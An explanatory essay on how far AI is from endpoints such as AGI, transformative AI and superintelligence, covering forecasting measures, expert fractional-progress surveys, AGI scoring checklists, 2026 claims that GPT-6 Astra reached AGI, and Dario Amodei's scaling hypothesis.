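# How far AI progress is from its endpoint, and what that implies for forecasts of transformative AI

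## What is the endpoint of AI progress, and what does being far from it mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work for which people use their minds. Most of its recent progress has come from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, calculate and operate other software. Forecasters disagree a lot about when such systems will change the world. This usually reflects a disagreement about how far along AI already is and what kind of work is left. Any answer depends on the *endpoint*, the state to which the remaining distance is measured, and people use at least four endpoints that are far apart.

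### The candidate endpoints

Most forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, but almost everyone defines it differently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, collected several definitions in a 2026 essay. OpenAI has used two, systems "generally smarter than humans" and autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, defines it by the ability to learn new skills efficiently, outside the training data. A system that had practised every task in advance could meet Google DeepMind's definition but fail Chollet's.

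*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. Because this definition is based on consequences, a system too narrow to count as AGI could still be transformative, and AGI could exist for years without transforming the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something like the second case. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their view, the important thing is long-term diffusion, the gradual spread of AI through the economy.

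*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped make "AGI" a common term, sees no reason for progress to stop at AGI. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Energy, heat and the speed of light impose *physical limits* on any computer, and these limits lie beyond superintelligence. AI's *ceiling* is the highest level it could reach before physical or practical limits stop further progress.

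One person can consistently think that one of these endpoints is near and another is remote. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in an interview in January 2026 that "God AI" would come on "galactic scales" of time. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* reports that he meant a model that understands human language, genomes, molecules and physics "all supremely well". Eight months later Huang announced that AGI, a different endpoint, had arrived.

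### Four meanings of distance

Even if we agree on the endpoint, "far" can mean several things. People usually measure the distance in years, which depends on both how much work remains and how fast it gets done. Someone who expects AGI in two years may still believe that an enormous amount of work remains, but that the labs will do it quickly.

We can also measure the distance by the number of missing *insights*, new ideas that let AI do more with the same resources. Most insights are small, but a few might start a new *paradigm*, a broad approach to building AI, as large language models are today. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has this kind of distance in mind when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would learn better than they do, despite having read far less. More chips alone would not obviously produce such a system.

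Distance in computation is easier to put a number on. *Effective compute* is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a doubling of efficiency counts as a doubling of computation. Forecasters count it in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, compared the effective compute it would take to train AGI with the amount for an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess, which he gives in the summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, was that AGI needs 10,000 times more. That is four orders of magnitude, which a lab could cover with, say, a hundred times more computation and algorithms a hundred times better. If *G* is the gap and *g* the factor by which effective compute grows each year, then

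years to close the gap = log *G* ÷ log *g*

With *G* at 10,000, crossing the gap takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year and about 8.4 years if it grows threefold. That value of *G* was a guess made in 2023, and it is measured from the 20% milestone, which may not be where today's systems are.

Finally, distance from the endpoint can be measured by the share of tasks AI cannot yet do. Davidson's milestones use such shares, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a related measure, the share of human mental abilities that AI has. It gives AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people and converts the results into an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100%, with a well-educated adult as the standard. One problem with shares is deciding how to weight the tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says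 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A share also doesn't measure how difficult the remaining tasks are, and the last 5% may well take longer than the first 95%.

AGI can be close by one of these measures and far by another. Suppose AI can do 95% of tasks, and the rest require a single idea that nobody has had yet. AGI is then close by share of tasks and by number of missing insights, but it could arrive next month or in 2060. Or suppose no idea is missing, but training AGI takes four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. That sounds far, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it is only four years away. Two forecasters who both call AGI "far" may therefore be using different measures and disagree about when it will arrive.

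### Discontinuity and takeoff

Two more terms describe how the remaining distance might shrink. A *discontinuity* is an advance that puts a measure well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a simple example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

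(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

The group calls anything of at least ten years "substantial" and anything of at least a hundred years "large".

The result depends heavily on the earlier trend. If the technology had been improving by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would have been a discontinuity of only five years. That is below AI Impacts' threshold, and about the size of the discontinuity that the group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds in computer chess in 2007. If progress stagnates for a long time and then catches up with the earlier trend, that does not count as a discontinuity at all, because the calculation subtracts the years that passed.

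*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level, or somewhat below it, to far above it. Writers disagree about where it begins and ends. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it begins at roughly human level and ends at an intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff in this sense lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson, in the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, has takeoff begin when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and end at 100%, because he thinks the more important disagreement is about this earlier period. His takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a person could predict a slow takeoff in Davidson's sense and a fast one in Bostrom's without contradiction.

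A fast takeoff does not require a discontinuity either. If AI systems improve AI research, each advance may come only a little sooner than the last, with none far above the trend. AI Impacts accepts that such growth, if fast enough, would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He had earlier put OpenAI 70 to 80% of the way there. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that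 OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between the previous model and the next one.

Huang wrote without hedging on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition of AGI to check his claim against. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), but he didn't mention that standard in his September post.

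The AGI Society, which lists an academic conference and a journal on the subject among its activities, published its own check on September 10. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins with the complaint that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, although The Next Web credits Brockman with OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans", which is a definition but hardly a test. The society therefore compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to ten varied tasks proposed by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who count eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

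The society's comparison is limited because there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and nobody has run Astra on many of the proposed ones. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's available results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, and Astra formalized and verified it.

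The most debated number was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, so Astra could reuse earlier work. OpenAI already knew how much this mattered from an earlier model, in which its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect.

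Judging by ARC Prize's full results, memory seems to have held Astra back more than puzzle-solving did. Across settings for how much the model reasons, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and never below 96.7% in the one with better memory. With the better memory, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. The distance left on this one test depends on the harness, at 37.3 percentage points in the standard one and 0.1 in the one with better memory.

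Other people's verdicts depend mostly on what they wanted AGI to be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. On this view, the first language models were already general, just not very good. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also rate breadth and performance separately in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, by contrast, told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

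Transformative AI looks further off, at least to investors. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Roytburg interviewed, looks for signs of it in real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. Investors could be wrong about this. But Huang's announcement and Halperin's reading of the markets are compatible if AGI and transformative AI are different endpoints.

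The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this confusion to driving to the Bay Area. From far away, "the Bay Area" describes the destination well, but the closer you get, the harder it is to say what would count as arriving. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, an earlier piece from January 2025, uses the analogy of a holiday in New York and goes further, concluding that people argue about whether AGI is here because it is so close.

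That conclusion seems too quick. Toner, who calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", agrees that today's systems are inside it, past some definitions and well short of others. But she also thinks AI's abilities are so jagged that it could meet some definitions long before others. She advises naming the milestone one cares about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

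### What people infer from the distance

Beliefs about how far AI is from its endpoint matter mainly because people base other expectations on them, such as that a long way to go makes a sudden jump more likely. If today's systems lack something essential, adding it might improve them suddenly, particularly if there is an *overhang*, meaning computing power already built that a new algorithm could use immediately. AI Impacts discusses a version of this argument in which intelligence is simple, so a few discoveries would each bring huge progress, but finds it weak because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are rare.

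People also infer that the search could end early, because someone could find the missing idea by accident, perhaps as soon as next month, unlike building a thousand data centers. A forecaster who thinks AGI is one insight away could therefore expect to wait decades and still take seriously the chance of a very short wait.

The remaining inference is that if the ceiling is far above human ability, advanced systems might achieve things in science and engineering that would take people centuries, or that people would never manage. This inference depends on the distance from human level to the ceiling, which is the same whether AGI came in September 2026 or is still fifty years away.

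## How do people estimate the share of the way already covered?

One way to estimate how far AI has come is to ask people who have watched it for a long time. The economist Robin Hanson tried this in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and a conference that summer made him wonder how much the field had achieved since. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in words. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was pretty good, given how hard the problem is.

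### Hanson's method

Hanson asks experts to think of three points: where their subfield of AI was twenty years ago, where it is now, and where it would have to be to match human abilities. The experts then estimate the fraction *f* of the whole distance that the subfield has covered. If that took *T* years, and progress continues at the same average speed, then

years left = *T* ÷ *f* − *T*

Hanson's own guess, for the areas he knew best, was 5 to 10% in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The two ends of that range give

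20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years

20 ÷ 0.10 − 20 = 180 years

He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". He also asked people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might choose areas that look important now only because those areas went well.

The formula is very sensitive when the fraction is small. Changing the answer from 1% to 2% reduces the remaining time from 1,980 years to 980, and I doubt anyone can distinguish 1% from 2% by looking back over a career.

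Hanson kept asking the question at conferences and workshops until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, and the table below shows some of them. The last column is the year the subfield would reach human level according to the formula.

| Expert, year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change in speed | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 2392 |
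| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | Before 1993 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3994 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
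| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 2196 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5997 |

According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median answer in Hanson's survey implied human-level AI (HLAI) in 2392. But Hanson surveyed about 15 people he happened to meet, and he had already published his own guess.

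### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Each named a subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time, so *T* differed from person to person. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those from people who thought their subfield had already reached it. It assumed that progress would continue at its past average speed and that human-level AI would come when the median subfield reached human level.

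| Group | Median years left from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36 | 2056 |
| Answered for machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Answered for a narrow subfield | 44 | 2064 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 142 | 2162 |

Estimates of the time left vary most with the researcher's experience, which shouldn't affect them if progress is steady. Suppose a subfield moves one unit a year and has 60 units to go. A researcher who started 30 years ago has seen it cover 30 units out of 90, or a third, and the formula gives 60 years left. A researcher who started five years ago has seen it cover 5 units out of 65, which also gives 60 years. So the gap between 24 years and 142 means either that progress had not been steady or that some of the researchers misjudged it.

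Acceleration is the obvious explanation for the difference between newcomers' and veterans' answers. Two-thirds of the respondents said their subfield was speeding up, and the newcomers had only seen the fast years. If the acceleration was going to continue, the newcomers' answers were the better guide, though still too cautious, whereas the veterans' long average was better if the acceleration was temporary. AI Impacts points out that newcomers may also overrate what they have just seen. Only eight people had at least 20 years' experience, so I wouldn't rely much on the figure of 142.

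Together, the broad and narrow answers imply that machine learning as a whole will reach human level 12 years before its parts do. This is odd, because the whole presumably can't reach human level until each part has. Perhaps people who think about the whole field remember its successes, while people who think about their own area remember what doesn't work.

### The conflict with direct forecasts

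Researchers gave much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI would arrive. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that the usual answer was thirty or forty years, while Hanson's fractions implied centuries. She offered nine possible explanations. One is that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, and extrapolating from the past corrects for this. Others are that Hanson's sample was too small, that he inspires "modesty or agreement" in the people he talks to, and that researchers expect a few fast subfields to be enough for human-level AI. She also said that either kind of answer might be meaningless.

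Respondents to the 2016 survey answered both questions. When asked directly, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years, or by 2056, the same year that the fractions implied. This suggests that much of the conflict came from which people Hanson had asked. But the exact match must be partly luck, because it depends on the mix of newcomers and veterans in the survey, and other ways of asking directly for a date gave less consistent answers.

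### Why a straight line can go badly wrong

Another explanation on Grace's list is that people may have the wrong scale in mind. Suppose you put $1,000 into an account that grows by 10% a year, and you want $1 million. After twenty years you have $6,727, which is 0.57% of the way in dollars. From that percentage, Hanson's formula gives almost 3,500 more years, but the account will reach $1 million in about 52 more years.

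The formula works if you measure progress by the logarithm of the balance, which rises by the same amount every year:

log(6,727 ÷ 1,000) ÷ log(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 27.6%

20 ÷ 0.276 − 20 ≈ 52 years

After twenty years, the account has covered half a percent of the distance if you measure in dollars, or more than a quarter if you measure in years. The two figures differ because nearly all of the dollar growth comes at the end. Reaching the first $100,000 takes 48 years, and the other $900,000 takes 24.

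The computing power available to AI researchers increased roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson first asked his question. If that growth covered 5% of the distance, then another 372 years at the same rate would bring 18.6 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of about 10<sup>56</sup>. That is vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains, and more than conventional computers could do at the limits of physics with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. So the experts' fractions may have been reasonable descriptions of the past, but extrapolating them in a straight line gives an absurd result.

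Someone who thinks computing power isn't the bottleneck can resist this argument. If AI mostly needs decades of hard thinking, even much more powerful hardware wouldn't bring it much sooner. But then the experts' estimates of the share covered would have to reflect ideas arriving at a steady rate, and most of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their subfields was accelerating.

A logarithmic scale has problems too, because nobody knows how much computation human-level AI needs, whereas the saver knows that the target is $1 million. The growth also has to continue. Computation for the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year for a while in the 2010s, and no economy could pay for thirty years of that. A newcomer who extrapolated from those years could have been too optimistic, for the same reason that a veteran could have been too pessimistic.

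The choice of subfield matters about as much as the choice of scale. AI Impacts uses the median subfield to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. If human-level AI needs every subfield in Hanson's sample, it won't arrive until human-understandable explanation does, some time after the year 5997. If it needs only a few, it could arrive very soon. The subfields also may not advance separately, since one large language model can translate, summarize and answer questions.

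### How the extrapolations have done

Language is the easiest case to check. Cardie's answer implied human level in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. Those tests don't cover everything that researchers meant by natural language processing in 1993, but GPT-5 got this result 68 years before Cardie's date. Vision has progressed more slowly, and GPT-5 got 4 points out of 10 for it. The definition leaves out physical skills, so it doesn't test Dollar's answer about robotic grasping.

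The forecasts for human-level AI as a whole are harder to grade, though the people with the least experience have done best so far. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September 2026, even the newcomers' forecast of 2044 was 18 years too late. If he is wrong, 2044 and 2056 could still turn out to be good guesses, but 2392 looks very hard to defend.

### Scoring AI against a list of abilities

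Checklists compare current systems directly with people, so they don't depend on anyone remembering what AI was like twenty years ago. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how abilities correlate in human test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points and made up of narrower ones. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

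| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

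Evaluators use the best tests they can find and judge for themselves whether a system can do each task, so two of them could give the same system different scores. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" may suggest. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that other weights would be reasonable.

*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 30 points higher than GPT-4, a gain made in about two years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take just under three more years, which puts AGI in 2028. But both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, so extrapolating from that score alone implies that AGI never arrives. In August 2026, the paper's website still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

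One of the co-authors, Adam Khoja, went through the gaps with the writer Laura Hiscott. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, distinguish three sizes of advance: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They name five main gaps:

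- Visual reasoning, such as imagining how an object would look if it turned.
- World modeling, meaning an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave.
- Hallucination, or stating false information with confidence.
- Spatial navigation memory, or keeping track of where one is.
- Continual learning, which would let a model keep what it learns after its training ends.

They think ordinary engineering can probably close the first four, and that continual learning needs a standard breakthrough.

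Their evidence is good for some of these. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On a test of spatial navigation memory, the same models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Some gaps may share a cause. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone describes the puzzles in words, so part of what looks like weak reasoning is probably poor visual perception. Improving it would raise scores in several categories.

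The case for world modeling is much weaker. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to fix this, but they have no trend to support that expectation.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with no long-term memory storage can't score more than 90%, so this is also a forecast of when the breakthrough in continual learning will come.

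### Brockman's 70 to 80%

Some estimates are made without a list. In spring 2026 Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that by his own definition of AGI he was "basically like 70-80% there". He reasoned that AI was already superhuman at many tasks, including writing code, but still struggled with some very basic ones. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He admitted that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science.

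Brockman also told Kantrowitz that new models around December 2025 had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. His example was a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code. For much of 2025, getting AI to build it took about four hours and several prompts. In December it took one prompt. The 20% and 80% figures are shares of tasks, and he didn't say how they related to his 70 to 80% estimate.

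The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the question is based on a confusion. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, quotes a lecture in which Marcus describes models that can't label the parts of an elephant, or that draw five hands when asked for three. Marcus gave the lecture in October 2025, before the models that impressed Brockman came out. But Brockman agreed that basic failures remained, and the two men disagree mainly about what the failures mean. Brockman sees them as the last 20 or 30% of the way to AGI, while Marcus takes them as a sign that the whole approach is wrong. If Marcus is right, the percentage covered along that approach is a poor measure of how close AGI is.

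Unlike Hanson's question, Brockman's estimate has no starting point. We don't know whether he was counting from the founding of OpenAI, from GPT-4 or from the invention of the computer, so we can't work out a speed from it. His colleagues may also use a different scale. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company at 80% of the way to AGI, according to 董 in *OpenAI押注Astra*, a Chinese report on a *TIME* article of August 26. On September 3, Brockman said OpenAI had reached AGI. Unless the company covered the last fifth of the way in about a week, the two executives were measuring different things.

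### What 90% would mean

Even a careful estimate of the percentage completed can be a poor guide to the time left. Suppose AGI needs ten parts, and researchers work on all of them at once. Nine take two years and the tenth takes twenty. After two years the score is 90%, and Hanson's formula gives less than three months to go. The score then stays at 90% for 18 years. If AGI needs every part, it arrives only when the slowest one is finished, however quickly the score rises.

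One response is to average the parts differently. The AGI Score is a simple mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = (mean of *s*<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s* is a system's score on each ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At 0 it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For GPT-5, these three averages are 58%, 16% and 0%, though the 58% comes from a slightly earlier version of the scores. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

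I think the criticism is right, but the new numbers aren't much more reliable than the old one. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its zero for memory storage with a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth instead, it would get about 31%. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But it is easy to find a benchmark result close to almost any number. In the AGI Society's comparison, GPT-6 Astra's results range from 41.4% to 99.9% depending on the benchmark.

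The stricter averages show how much one part could matter. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, the ordinary mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

The usefulness of a system with nine parts out of ten depends on which part is missing and what the job is. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. It would be like a brilliant colleague who forgets everything overnight. They could solve a hard mathematics problem within a day, but after a year they would know no more about your company than when they started. GPT-5 is a bit like this, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

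People can also work around a capability that a model lacks. Developers already give models very long inputs so that the models don't need to remember anything. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They may be right, but workarounds can be surprisingly good. Astra got an almost perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it used software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. A model with a poor memory could already do nearly all work like those games, as long as other software stores the information it needs.

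## Why do some researchers think the end is close and needs no new discovery?

Some of the people who build these models expect more training and better engineering to close the remaining gaps, without any big new idea. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued this at length. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was most surprised by how few people recognized how close the end was.

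Amodei uses the phrase to mean that models are about to reach the top of the human range, not that progress is about to slow. He describes them as moving from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD and professional work, with coding ability further ahead. He calls the endpoint a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as people who work on computers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and in February he was sure that nobody had reached it. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he told Patel, adding that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed.

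### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's confidence comes from an idea he wrote down in a document that he dates to 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". At the time, people worked on robotics, reasoning and game-playing as separate problems, each with its own methods. He thought that the clever methods didn't matter very much and that only a few things did. As he remembers it, he listed seven:

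1. The amount of raw computation.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad a range it covers.
4. How long the training lasts.
5. An objective function, meaning the score that training tries to improve, that keeps working at enormous scale.
6. and 7. Techniques such as normalization, which keep the numbers inside the model stable so that all the computation does useful work.

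Two objectives have worked so far. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei says that both follow the same pattern, in which performance rises by a similar amount each time training increases by the same factor:

score = *a* + *b* × log<sub>10</sub>(amount of training)

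If ten times as much training adds 15 points to a test score, the next factor of ten adds another 15 but costs ten times as much. An AI company that relies on this approach may not need new ideas, but it needs rapidly growing resources or a cheaper way to get the same training.

OpenAI's chief scientist holds a related view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI's many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a predictor on a very large body of data.

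People who doubt this often point out that reinforcement learning seems to teach narrow skills. Amodei answers that pre-training started out narrow too. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a small collection that he remembers as fan fiction, and what it learned didn't carry over well to other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which covered far more subjects, and the model began to generalize. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

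He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern. Labs started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. Once the range of tasks is wide enough, models should get better at tasks that no lab trained them on.

### The odds he gives

When Amodei first saw these trends in 2019, he thought they had about a 50% chance of leading this far. By February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. He split the remaining 10% equally between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and his one technical doubt, about tasks whose results are hard to check.

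Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell success from failure. A computer can run a program and see whether it works, so Amodei expects models to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years, barring disruptions. It is much harder to score a plan for a mission to Mars, a novel, or a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Patel thought Amodei's doubt about such tasks suggested that models don't really generalize, because a model that did would improve at both kinds of task, as people do. Amodei replied that models already transfer a lot of what they learn from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, which is why he is almost sure. In his bad scenario, the transfer is only partial. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this, because proofs are among the easiest things to check.

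He guesses it will arrive much sooner than ten years from now, with about even odds that it takes one to two years, or perhaps one to three. If the even odds apply to three years, his ten-year figure of 90% leaves about 40% for the years from 2029 to 2036. So if nothing has arrived by early 2029, he could still think there was an 80% chance of it in the following seven years (40 of the 50 points left). These numbers are rough, and later in the same conversation he raised the ten-year figure to 95 or 99%.

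### What the hypothesis predicts

If Amodei is right, forecasters can extrapolate from past trends, and no single advance should push AI far above those trends. He describes a "soft takeoff" along smooth but steep exponentials. Gaps that look fundamental should also shrink as labs scale up and do more engineering. His example is computer use, where he remembers models going from about 15% to 65 or 70% on a standard test in a little over a year. A gap that stayed the same size while computation grew a hundredfold would be evidence against his view.

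Extrapolating requires a good scale for measuring progress, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI doesn't have one. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming, a point on a benchmark can represent different amounts of ability. Amodei's ladder of students has this problem too, because nobody knows whether the step from college student to Nobel Prize winner is bigger than the one from high school to college. "Exponential" describes the inputs to AI, such as computation and money, better than it describes ability.

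The trends have not been perfectly steady on the scales we have. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the group's capability index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that the same method caused a similar speedup at Anthropic more than a year later. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in early 2024 would have underestimated later progress. The error was not large by the standards of AI forecasting, but it came from a change of method, and under the hypothesis such changes should be unimportant.

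### Patel's objections

Patel's main objection is that language models learn from trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), far more than any person sees. Paraphrasing the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, Patel suggests that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need so much data, which would mean the labs are scaling the wrong thing.

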